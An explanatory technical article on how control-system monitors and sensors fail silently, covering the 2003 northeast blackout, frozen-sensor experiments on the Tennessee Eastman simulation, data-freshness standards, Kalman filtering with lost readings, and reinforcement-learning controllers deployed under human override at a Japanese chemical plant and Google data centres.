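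By the time his colleagues noticed, the Stuart–Atlanta line had touched a tree and shut off. The line belonged to another utility under PJM's oversight, and MISO did not receive its status automatically. At 3:09 an engineer suspected that the line was out, but an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. They spent another 20 minutes trying to get the program to solve with the wrong status before they phoned PJM. The loss of the line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, and it contributed to the blackout only by disabling the tool that could have warned of the danger there.

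FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data accumulated. The main server failed at 2:41. Its software moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled there, and the backup failed at 2:54. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08. The start-up diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff believed they had repaired the server. They didn't check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working.

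While both servers were down, the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual 1 to 3. Paper charts of grid conditions kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last value received.

Three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines failed after hitting overgrown trees, each while carrying less than its rated load, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Starting at 3:39, sixteen 138 kV lines also failed, which cut off about 600 MW of customer load in and around Akron. When the Sammis–Star line shut off, the disturbance spread beyond Ohio, and within seven minutes more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone down.

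American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, had warned the operators by telephone. It called at 2:32 to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly shut off, and again at 3:19 with confirmation from its own equipment. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. The lack of alarms led AEP to treat its own correct recording as possibly a "fluke".

The Task Force calculates that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had an hour to do this after losing their first large line, but they had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers and, for most of that hour, did not know they needed to. Better information would not have solved every problem, since the Task Force also blames FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its grid's voltage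 limits and its failure to cut back trees.

### How a state estimator works

A grid has too many junctions for operators to measure everything at each one. A state estimator uses scattered measurements and a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every junction, including its phase angle (its timing within the alternating cycle), as *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) explains. The report is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards.

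The program first uses the reported positions of switches to work out which lines are connected. That determines what each meter should read in any state of the grid. The program then searches for the state that best fits the actual readings, using the same weighted sum of squares as data reconciliation. Here, however, the equations depend on line status, so one wrong status changes the expected reading of every nearby meter.

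Suppose two identical lines join stations A and B, and 600 MW flows from A to B. One meter measures the power leaving A, another the power arriving at B, and a third the flow on line 1. Line 2 has no meter. Each meter is accurate to about 10 MW. Now line 2 shuts off and line 1 takes the whole flow, so all three meters correctly read 600 MW.

If the model still lists line 2 as connected, its equations require the two lines to share the flow equally. With $f$ on each line, the station meters should read $2f$ and the line meter $f$. The program therefore minimises

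$$2\left(\frac{600-2f}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{600-f}{10}\right)^2,$$

which gives $f = 333$. This leaves a residual of 67 MW at each station meter and 267 MW at the line meter. The sum of squares is 800, when ordinary meter error would give about 2. No state of the modelled grid can produce these readings, because the modelled grid isn't the real one.

The usual treatment for a bad meter, discarding the reading that fits least well, makes this worse. The program would drop the correct reading from line 1. The two station meters would then agree on 300 MW per line, and the error would no longer show, even though line 1 is carrying 600 MW.

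A real estimator solves much larger, nonlinear systems of equations by repeated approximation, and if a status is wrong, the approximations may never converge. According to the Task Force, the estimator may find no solution, or it may produce one that the software labels as having a high degree of error. Both happened at MISO that afternoon.

Losing the estimate also disables contingency analysis, the program that uses the estimate to simulate the loss of each important line or generator in turn. Grid operators are supposed to keep the system able to survive any single loss. In the two-line example, a contingency analysis based on the wrong status would find that line 2 could take over if line 1 failed, when in fact station B would lose power.

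An estimator's failure to solve at least shows that something is wrong. Another MISO tool, which checked the loading on selected groups of lines, gave no such warning. Its model still included Harding–Chamberlin after that line was lost at 3:05, so its results looked plausible but were based on an outdated grid. The tool predicted that losing Hanna–Juniper, which failed 27 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin, would cause no overload.

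MISO's model was a replica, a copy of machine state held outside the component that owns it. Replicas need a rule for how soon the owner must pass on a change. In 2003 the industry's shared outage database had no such rule, and some companies posted changes at once while others posted them only once a day. After the blackout NERC required MISO to set up an exchange of outage information with its neighbours and to be able to run its estimator and contingency analysis at least every ten minutes. The Task Force also wanted a rule barring computer staff from changing the effectiveness of a monitoring tool without the knowledge and consent of the people operating the grid, which would directly address the forgotten trigger.

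These tools still fail sometimes. NERC counted 103 losses of state estimation or contingency analysis from 2018 to 2020, or 47% of all reported failures in grid control software. None of the reported failures caused customers to lose power. The number reported each year fell steeply, but this is weak evidence of better reliability because a 2019 change in reporting rules led companies to believe they no longer had to report partial failures.

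### Monitors that announce their own failure

FirstEnergy's alarm system could not signal its own failure, so a failed system looked the same to an operator as a working one with no alarms to display. The operator's report to the computer staff came 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

The standard remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it is working. A second program, often called a watchdog, raises an alarm when the signal stops. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and an alarm after three missed beats, the operators would have known of the failure within about half a minute.

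A heartbeat's usefulness depends on where in the program it originates. FirstEnergy's diagnostics at 3:08 confirmed that the alarm process was running, but it was not completing any work. A heartbeat that showed only that the process was running would have continued all afternoon. A better heartbeat comes at the end of the job. The system creates a harmless test alarm every minute, and the watchdog checks that the alarm reaches the operator's screen.

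Operators can also use a cruder check, which is to watch for unusually long gaps between alarms. Suppose a control room normally receives six alarms an hour at random times. A working system would then go a full hour without one only about once in 400 hours ($e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$). An hour without alarms should have looked suspicious on a hot afternoon with sagging voltages.

The watchdog must also keep running through any fault that stops the program it watches. NERC now requires each reliability coordinator to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails, and NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires the same of transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply with demand. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stalled alarm processor must not also stop the monitor. However, the drafters removed the word "independent"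 from the requirement, and the monitor may be an application within the same system. Such a monitor can meet the requirement, but a failed server or an overloaded network could still stop both programs. Handovers to backup equipment also remain a concern. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new guidance on a failover event in a grid's remote monitoring and control system.

Showing the age of data protects against a different failure, in which the display works but its data has stopped updating. The flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts would have been harder to overlook beside a label reading "last update 2:54". According to NERC's rationale, operators' displays may need to flag problems such as values that have not updated within a set period or that someone entered by hand. A timeout applies the same check on data age to a single sensor. NERC also requires companies to show operators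 the quality of an analysis result, for example whether the estimator converged and how far its answer is from the measurements.

Whether an automatic controller would have done better in 2003 depends on which data it used. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting valid measurements after the alarms failed, and passed them on to MISO and AEP. A controller that read line flows directly could have detected the loss of Harding–Chamberlin within seconds. One that relied on the alarm list would have received an empty list and done nothing, and one that relied on MISO's model would have planned as if out-of-service lines were still in service.

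### An agent that reads packet counts

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a software agent that defends an industrial network against intruders. The agent has an incomplete view by design. The test network has three supervisory computers and two PLCs, which control two water tanks. Everything, including the tanks, is software that imitates the real equipment.

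Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets. One covers traffic between the network's segments, three cover the supervisory computers, and two cover the PLCs. The agent then either does nothing or resets one supervisory computer, one tank process, or everything at once. A reset reboots the equipment and replaces its passwords and network address, which can briefly interrupt production.

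To learn what the counts mean, Le and Stadler ran the network for 40,000 periods, or 14 days, with simulated intrusions and ordinary background traffic. A full model would have needed far more data, because traffic could depend on the condition of every computer and tank and on the agent's last action, which makes 52,500 combinations. At about 2,000 observations each, collecting the data would have taken some 100 million periods, or roughly a century. Le and Stadler therefore assumed that the counts depend only on what the intruder is doing at that moment.

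The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network because its view is limited. Each guess specifies how far the intruder has got on every computer and whether each tank process is normal or corrupted. Every 30 seconds, the software updates each guess using a model of how intruders and resets change the network, then favours the guesses that make the latest counts likely. If the first tank is corrupted in 150 of the 500 guesses, the agent estimates a 30% probability that it is corrupted.

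Like a state estimator, this method infers hidden conditions from a few measurements and a model. But it always produces an answer, because the software rescales the weights of the guesses to add up to 1 even if every guess fits the traffic badly. The total before rescaling measures how well the model fits, much as the residuals do in a state estimator, and an operator could set an alarm on it.

Le and Stadler tested the agent against three intruder strategies, with 20 runs of 100 periods for each. Its total cost, a score that combines the intruder's progress, corrupted tanks and resets, was close to that of a comparison agent with a full view of the network's state. The agent beat two simpler agents that used only recent packet counts. In simulation, the simpler agent that used four periods of counts tended to do worse than the one that used a single period. The best agent also did somewhat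 worse on the imitation network than in the simpler simulation it had trained in.

These results support the method for tracking an intruder, but Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent needs a model of how the intruder behaves to update its guesses. Le and Stadler did not test the method on other networks or types of attack.

The results don't show that the agent can judge when it is safe to restart a tank. Even the comparison agent's "full" view contains only the labels normal and corrupted, with no water level, flow or valve position. Each reset of a tank process loses 3 points, and each period in which the process is corrupted loses 10. Looking one period ahead, a reset therefore improves the expected score once the probability of corruption passes 30%. At that threshold, seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process.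 That may be acceptable if an interruption is harmless, but the penalty is 3 points whatever the tank is doing.

Suppose a restart takes 90 seconds, the water level can rise by up to 10 cm a minute, and the rim is 20 cm above the set point. If the water starts at the set point, it needs at least two minutes to reach the rim, so the restart is safe. If the level is already 10 cm too high, the tank can overflow after one minute. The packet counts could be identical in both cases. Resetting a PLC also breaks its connection to the supervisory computers until they receive its new address, so the operators may be unable to see the level while nothing is controlling it.

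FirstEnergy's staff faced a similar choice in 2003. After the operator reported the dead alarms at 3:42 p.m., they discussed a complete restart of the control software but decided against it, because the grid was precarious and a restart would have left them with even fewer working tools. A complete restart early the next morning did clear the fault. Whether or not they chose well that afternoon, the staff considered the condition of the process, which the agent cannot do.

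Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety and treats every action as taking effect immediately. They plan to test the agent on an industrial testbed with a partner company and to add safety constraints there. Those constraints can prevent the overflow only if the agent, or a fixed rule that can block its resets, reads the tank's level. Pogorelec suggests a more modest use that needs no reinforcement learning, in which a console shows the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer. An operator who can also see the tank would then still decide whether to restart.

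## A frozen sensor value in a simulated chemical plant

FirstEnergy's operators overlooked the flat lines on their charts. An automatic controller with a frozen input keeps correcting the last error it received, whether or not that error still exists. In experiments on a simulated chemical plant with one sensor value frozen, the plant shut down in as little as 39 minutes or not at all, depending on which sensor froze and what it read at that moment.

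### The Tennessee Eastman process

The simulation is the Tennessee Eastman process, which J. J. Downs and E. F. Vogel published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. It imitates a real plant but omits some details to protect trade secrets. Four gases, labelled A, C, D and E, react to form two liquid products, and a cooling system removes the heat from the reactions. A condenser and a separator split the products from the unreacted gas, a compressor returns the gas to the reactor, and a stripping column cleans the products. A small purge valve releases by-products and inert gas that would otherwise accumulate.

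The plant has 41 measurements and 12 valves. Nineteen of the measurements are chemical analyses that arrive 6 or 15 minutes late, so some of the data are old even when everything works.

The simulation shuts the plant down when the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals (kPa) or 175 °C, or when any of three vessels holds too much or too little liquid. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, point out that the plant costs least to run when reactor pressure is as close as possible to the shutdown limit. Keeping a 100 kPa margin adds about 5% to the cost, so a plant optimised for cost has little room for error.

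The simulated plant depends on its controllers at all times because the process is unstable without feedback, as *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) notes. Researchers still use the simulation as a benchmark. For example, *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) tests a learned fault detector on it.

### How a value freezes unnoticed

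A PLC stores each incoming measurement in a memory slot and reads the slot on every scan. If no new measurement arrives, the slot still holds the last one and the program runs as usual. *Driving Cyber-Physical Systems to Unsafe Operating Conditions by Timing DoS Attacks* (Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2014) notes that almost every device in a control system has to deal with old data, but that published literature rarely explains how. Tests at Idaho National Laboratory and other sites showed several situations in which an old value could stay in a system indefinitely.

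Many devices save bandwidth by reporting a value only when it has changed by a set amount, so when a device sends nothing, the level may be steady or the device may have failed. The receiving computer can request a fresh value when a timer runs out, but some systems restart the timer when they send the request, not when the answer arrives. If the answer is lost, the old value stays in place for another full period.

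An open network connection also doesn't prove that data is fresh. The most common finding in the tests was that a system never marked a sensor as offline while its connection stayed open, even if the connection carried no data. TCP, the internet's standard protocol for such connections, allows them to stay open without carrying data. It has an optional keep-alive message that checks whether the other end still answers, but the standard reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *TCP Keep-Alives* requires this option to be off by default, with a default waiting time of at least two hours. One frozen sensor can shut down the Tennessee Eastman plant in a third of that time.

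The instrument can also stick. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a tank was filling with petrol at 550 cubic metres an hour on the night of 10 December 2005. From about 3 a.m. its gauge showed an unchanging level, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), even though almost 1,300 cubic metres more had flowed in by 5:20, when the tank should have been full. The official report, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, describes an independent switch that was meant to stop the filling automatically. The switch didn't work, and the overflow led to a massive explosion.

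### Which frozen values shut the plant down

Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues held one sensor value constant while the simulated plant and all its other sensors kept running. Eighteen proportional-integral (PI) controllers ran the plant. The feed composition varied randomly, which the controllers can normally handle, and no operator intervened.

To find the worst case, the researchers froze each sensor at the lowest or highest value it reached in a run of up to 72 hours. They ran each test 50 times. The table gives the average time to shutdown, in hours, for some of the sensors.

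| Frozen sensor | Frozen at its lowest value | Frozen at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| C feed rate | 1.05 | 1.78 |
| Stripper outflow | 1.86 | 1.33 |
| Reactor level | 2.37 | 2.73 |
| Separator level | 5.50 | 3.49 |
| Reactor pressure | 8.56 | No shutdown |
| A feed rate | 22.22 (five runs only) | No shutdown |
| Purge rate | No shutdown | No shutdown |
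| Separator temperature | No shutdown | No shutdown |

The effect of a frozen pressure sensor depends on whether its reading is too low or too high. If it freezes at a low value, the controller closes the purge valve to raise the pressure, and the true pressure climbs to the shutdown limit. If it freezes at a high value, the controller opens the valve and the true pressure falls, which wastes material but moves the plant away from the shutdown limit. In the 2013 experiments, a constant high pressure reading raised operating costs and reduced output without causing a shutdown.

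Krotofil and Cárdenas found that a constant false temperature reading led to excessive reactor pressure whether the reading was too low or too high, and sooner when it was too high. A low reading makes the controller reduce cooling, and the reactions speed up steeply as the reactor warms. A high reading makes the controller cool too much. Pressure then rises, probably because a cold reactor turns less gas into liquid, so the gas accumulates faster than the small purge valve can release it.

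The harm also depends on how far the frozen value is from the set point. When Krotofil and Cárdenas froze the pressure reading for 10 hours starting at a random moment, the result ranged from a negligible disturbance to a shutdown. A shutdown was unlikely if the freeze lasted less than 10 hours and likely if it lasted more than 15.

A frozen reading does less damage when the plant runs steadily, because readings stay close to their set points. In the 2014 experiments, freezing the A feed reading never caused a shutdown without the varying feed, and the time to shutdown more than doubled for three other sensors, including the separator level. Noise also matters, because whatever noise is in a reading when it freezes becomes a constant bias.

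These times apply only to this plant under this set of controllers, and Krotofil and colleagues say other control schemes would need their own analysis. The times are pessimistic in one respect, because the model lacks the override controllers that many plants use to take over a valve when the process nears a limit. They are optimistic in another, because the simulated shutdown, like the interlocks in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, responds to the true process rather than the frozen sensor.

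### A tank that keeps filling

The tank from the delay example, with its gain of 0.7 and its rim 20 cm above the set point, shows the mechanism in miniature. Suppose the reading freezes when the level is $m$ centimetres too low. The controller then raises the level by $0.7m$ every minute, and the tank overflows after

$$t = \frac{20 + m}{0.7\,m}\ \text{minutes}.$$

| Frozen reading | Rise per minute | Time to overflow |
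|---|---|---|
| 1 cm too low | 0.7 cm | 30 minutes |
| 2 cm too low | 1.4 cm | 16 minutes |
| 5 cm too low | 3.5 cm | 7 minutes |
| 10 cm too low | 7.0 cm | 4 minutes |

A smaller gain only postpones the overflow, because the delay grows for as long as the reading stays frozen. If the delay were fixed, a small enough gain would always keep the loop stable.

An integral term makes the tank overflow sooner because it keeps adding up an error that never changes. Suppose the controller also raises the level by 10% of the accumulated error each minute. If the reading is frozen 2 cm too low, the level rises 1.6 cm in the first minute, 1.8 cm in the second and 2.0 cm in the third. The tank overflows in the tenth minute instead of the sixteenth.

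If the reading freezes exactly at the set point, the controller makes no correction, and the level stays constant only while the inflow does. If the inflow later increases enough to raise the level by half a centimetre a minute, the tank overflows 40 minutes later, and an operator would still see a reading at the set point throughout.

### Timestamps, quality flags and timeouts

OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data, attaches a status code to each value and can add two timestamps. The OPC Foundation's *DataValue* defines the source timestamp as the time when the value or its status last changed. The server timestamp is the time when the server, the program that passes the data on, received the value or when the value was last known to be accurate.

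The specification gives the example of a device that checks a value every half second and last sent an update three minutes ago. The source timestamp is three minutes old, but the server renews its own timestamp every half second because it treats the absence of a message as no change in the value. This works only while the connection is good. If the server wrongly treats a dead connection as good, it will keep putting new timestamps on a frozen value, and the source timestamp will not reveal the error because a steady value would also have an old one. A device that sends its value every few seconds, changed or not, removes the ambiguity.

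In OPC UA, the status code marks each value as good, uncertain or bad. A bad value comes without a number, so a controller can't use it by mistake. If communication fails, the server can still supply the last good value but must mark it as uncertain. Some older plant networks call such a value "bad, last known". The OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* require servers to translate that label to "uncertain", since a bad value can't carry a number. A controller that rejects only bad values would therefore accept a reading that the older network had marked as bad.

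A "good" label can also mean very little, because a server that doesn't support status information must mark every value as good. The standard makes the receiving program responsible for detecting old data from the timestamps.

That program needs a timeout, which should depend on how quickly the machine can reach a dangerous state. In one of the 2013 experiments, the pressure reading was falsely low for two hours at a time, and the controller brought the pressure back to normal within three hours of receiving true readings again. A frozen temperature reading leaves far less time, since the plant may shut down within 39 minutes.

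A timeout also needs a safe action. In the tank with a reading frozen 2 cm too low and no integral term, the level has risen by 4.2 cm when the timeout expires after three minutes. If the program then holds the valve in its last position, the level keeps rising by 1.4 cm a minute, because that position was chosen to raise it. The program has to move the valve back to where inflow and outflow balance, or stop the inflow altogether.

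### Safety-rated communication

For signals that protect people or equipment, the OPC Foundation specifies a stricter protocol, OPC UA Safety, which is also an international standard (IEC, *OPC Unified Architecture*, 2025). The receiver requests each value and times the reply with its own clock, so the two devices' clocks don't need to be synchronised. Each exchange carries a monitoring number, which identifies messages that arrive out of order. The reply also includes the sender's identity and a checksum that detects corrupted data.

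The OPC Foundation's *SafetyProvider and SafetyConsumer* specifies that if no valid reply arrives in time, a watchdog timer expires and the receiver triggers a safe reaction. The receiver checks this timer only once per program cycle, so it may react a full cycle late. The OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer management* recommends a cycle shorter than a quarter of the target response time, or under 250 milliseconds for a one-second target. It also warns that a timeout that is too short causes needless shutdowns.

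When errors become too frequent, the receiver replaces the real values with zeros and issues a warning that the application can check. Zero is a safe substitute for a signal that means "permission to run". But a level controller that did not check the warning would treat the tank as empty and close the outlet.

The protocol protects the message but does not detect a wrong measurement inside it. Buncefield's gauge could have sent a correctly numbered message every second, each with the same stuck level.

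### Estimating the state when readings are lost

Shutting down after every lost message would make many plants impossible to run. A controller can instead use a model to estimate the missing value until the next reading arrives. A Kalman filter predicts the machine's state and then corrects the prediction with each measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) adapts the filter to lost readings by skipping the correction when a reading is missing and carrying the prediction forward.

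How much loss such a filter can tolerate depends on how unstable the process is. Consider a process with a single variable,

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance with variance $Q$. If $a$ is 1.2, any error in the estimate grows by 20% per step until a reading corrects it. The variance of the error, its average squared size, therefore grows by a factor of $a^2 = 1.44$.

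Suppose that each reading is lost with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the readings that do arrive are exact. An arriving reading removes the error completely, so only the new disturbance $Q$ remains at the next prediction. A lost reading leaves the old error to grow. The long-run average variance $V$ must then satisfy

$$V = Q + p\,a^2\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{Q}{1 - p\,a^2}.$$

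The average stays finite only if $p$ is below $1/a^2$, which is about 0.69 for $a = 1.2$. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the same threshold holds when the readings are noisy.

| Readings lost | Average error variance, as a multiple of $Q$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 65% | 15.6 |
| 69% | 156 |

They also simulated a process with an $a$ of −1.25, for which the threshold is 64%. The error grew sharply when 70% of readings were lost, but not when 60% were.

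A plant with many variables has several patterns of motion, each with its own growth factor. Park and Sahai (2013) showed in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* that for most systems the limit on the fraction of readings lost is $1/|\lambda_{\max}|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the growth factor of the fastest-growing pattern. The exceptions have patterns that repeat in step with the sampling. In one example, two variables double in size at every step, one also changes sign each time, and the sensor reports only their sum. The filter needs readings from both odd and even steps to separate the two, so the tolerable loss falls from 25% to about 6%. Taking readings at slightly irregular intervals restores the higher limit.

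The threshold applies to the average error, so it isn't a safety limit. If readings are sent once a second and half are lost, a run of ten losses first occurs after about 34 minutes on average. With $a = 1.2$, an error present at the start of that run grows sixfold by the end, even though 50% loss is well below the threshold. Above the threshold, the error can still be small most of the time. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) proved that the error's distribution converges as long as some readings arrive, but rare long gaps produce errors so large that the average is infinite.

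All these results assume that the filter can identify missing readings. If a PLC fills each gap with the last value and doesn't flag it, the filter treats that value as a new measurement and adjusts a good prediction toward an old value. Estimation therefore depends on timestamps and quality flags.

### Learned controllers with lost or late data

A policy that acts on an old state can perform much worse when the machine changes quickly, as *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes. Slow valves add to the delay. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total delay matters to the decision. If a reading is two seconds old, the policy takes one second to run and the valve responds three seconds later, the effect is the same as acting instantly on a six-second-old reading.

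Random delays can also deliver readings in the wrong order. That paper assumes that the controller uses readings strictly in the order the machine produced them, so one late message holds up all the newer ones. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) argues against this because a car can't ignore an obstacle reported by a fast sensor while it waits for a slow one. Its method keeps estimating the current state from whatever readings have arrived, and incorporates late ones out of order. An agent trained on a wide range of delays performed much better when test delays were shorter, and only slightly worse when they were longer. This is encouraging for plants whose networks sometimes slow down, although the tests used simulated tasks.

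Lost commands cause a related problem, because the controller may not know what the machine has received. *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems* (Wafi, 2026) simulated an unstable process that received no input whenever a command was lost, at loss rates of 15%, 30% and more than 50%. It compared a reinforcement-learning policy with an adaptive controller, which keeps adjusting its own gain as it runs. Both rounded their commands to a limited set of levels to save bandwidth.

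Partway through each run, the process became more unstable. The reinforcement-learning policy responded faster and damped swings better in the conditions it had trained on, but the adaptive controller handled lost commands better. Wafi also varied the size of the change in the process through a parameter $\alpha$. Without control, swings grow by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ per step. The policy, which had trained at $\alpha = 1.5$, kept the process stable when $\alpha$ changed to 1 or 2 but failed at 3, while the adaptive controller kept it stable up to 18.

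The test conditions favoured the adaptive controller, which received an acknowledgement of each delivered command and could keep learning after the process changed. The reinforcement-learning policy had neither advantage and had trained on only one version of the process. The experiment is therefore good evidence against installing a fixed policy trained under a single set of conditions, but weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general. A fairer test would give both controllers the acknowledgements and train the policy on many versions of the process and many loss rates.

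Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues address part of this gap in *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026). Their controller learns both a control policy and a model of the machine, and uses the model to handle lost measurements and commands. They demonstrated it on two nonlinear systems and a power-system case.

Their losses were random, so new readings kept arriving to correct the model. After a permanent freeze, the controller has only the model's prediction. In a process with $a = 1.2$, an initial error of 1% of the sensor's range exceeds 10% after 13 steps, even if the model is perfect.

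## Reinforcement learning in working plants: a distillation column and cooling systems

A reinforcement-learning controller has set two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have used learned controllers to cool data centres and, in trials, two commercial sites. Engineers at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres moved in stages from taking the controllers' advice to giving them direct control, and all these projects kept ordinary controls ready to take over. In the cooling trials, some sensor readings stuck, drifted or went missing. The energy savings are well supported at some sites. Evidence about rare failures is much thinner, because the operating periods are short for observing them and nearly all the accounts come from the companies involved.

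### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber that was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat and steam warm the column, so using more waste heat saves steam. The liquid level must stay steady because swings harm the purity of the product. Rain or snow can upset the level by suddenly changing the air temperature.

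Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level and capture as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried and failed to automate the task with the plant's DCS and with advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to adjust the set points of PID loops. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company deliberately looked for such a task and left alone the loops that already worked. This choice also limited the risk, because a process that people can run by adjusting it every 15 minutes usually gives them time to notice a bad adjustment.

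Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. They tested it on a simulated chemical plant and on a laboratory rig of three connected water tanks with random disturbances before using it at Yokkaichi. There it sets the valve positions directly, with no PID loop between its output and the valves to correct a poor command.

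### Commissioning in stages

The project began in August 2020, and the algorithm trained on a simulator of the column. Control Global reports that the simulator was built from plant data, while Yokogawa (2022) says it was built from the plant's design information. The team may have used both. Both sources are incomplete, because design documents omit wear and plant data cover only the conditions that operators allowed.

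Engineers then ran the trained controller against past operating records to check whether its commands were stable and how it would have responded to problems. This test can reveal an absurd command but not its effects, because the recorded levels resulted from the operators' actions. The engineers also fed the controller live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain, or the energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

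For the next six months, operators reviewed each suggestion and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one suggested adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,500 chances to compare the controller's output with their own judgement. According to Sakura, this period reduced the risk and helped operators understand the model.

When operators enter the values manually, however, they can reject a bad suggestion before it affects the column, so the trial does not show whether the controller could have recovered from its effects. Manual entry also adds a delay that disappears under direct control. The number of rejected suggestions and the reasons for rejecting them would therefore be more informative than the length of the trial.

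The AI system began direct control on 17 January 2022. Fixed rules limited what it could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional operation. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

How much such limits help against a false reading depends on their values. Suppose an inflow valve can move by at most 2 percentage points every 15 minutes and must stay between 30% and 60% open. The valve is at 40% when the level reading freezes at a low value. The controller keeps opening the valve, but needs two and a half hours to reach the 60% limit, which gives operators time to respond. The position limit prevents an overflow only if the column can tolerate a valve that stays 60% open, and an interlock helps only if its own level reading is correct.

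### Thirty-five days, then four years

The AI ran the two valves for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. However, one staff member recalls that operators telephoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of and they were nervous.

Those calls show that the figure of zero takeovers leaves out occasions when an operator wanted to intervene. They also show a difficulty with human override. An operator may not be able to tell from the screen whether an unfamiliar valve movement is a clever way to save steam or a response to a faulty thermometer. If the thermometer is faulty, an operator who feels obliged to ask permission before intervening will lose time.

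The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year the controller coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. If that were half of all the steam the column used, for example, total steam use would have fallen by 20%. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems.

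It is less clear how long any one version of the controller ran. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and cited this as evidence of robustness. In Yokogawa's interviews, however, the staff describe a new, more stable version that started after the shutdown in April 2022, and further work on a successor. The two accounts may refer to different changes, or Yokogawa may count a revised model as the same one. Either way, a new version can respond differently to a bad reading, so the previous version's record is only partial evidence of how the new one will behave. The staff sensibly planned to return to the current model if a new one did not work.

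### From one column to a catalogue function

In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling the method as a service for its edge controllers, which are small industrial computers installed near the equipment. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents using the same algorithm were working at Fadhili, the oil company Aramco's gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents control the unit that removes acid gases. Le Fil IA reports that early measurements suggest savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation was still to come, and these figures need the same caution as before because Le Fil IA's reporting is automated. Using several agents on connected equipment also adds a risk that was absent at the Yokkaichi column, because one agent's response to a false reading becomes a real disturbance for the next.

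Yokogawa made AI control a standard CENTUM function in November 2026, so customers no longer have to commission a special project to get the algorithm. Each process still needs its own simulator, replay of past data and months of manual entry, but these steps are easier to skip when the function is standard. The four years of evidence from Yokkaichi come from a controller that went through all three steps.

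### Cooling data centres from the cloud

Google's cooling control system ran in the cloud rather than as a block inside a plant controller. It began in 2016 as a program that recommended settings to data-centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes cloud software that could control data centre cooling autonomously by 2018. Every five minutes, the software took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature, and the software chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety constraints. The local control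 system checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

The designers listed eight safety mechanisms:

- elimination of actions in which the software had low confidence
- verification of each action in the cloud and again on site
- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- constant communication between the cloud and the site
- automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation
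- a smooth transfer during failover
- ordinary rules as a backup
- a human override that took precedence over any AI action

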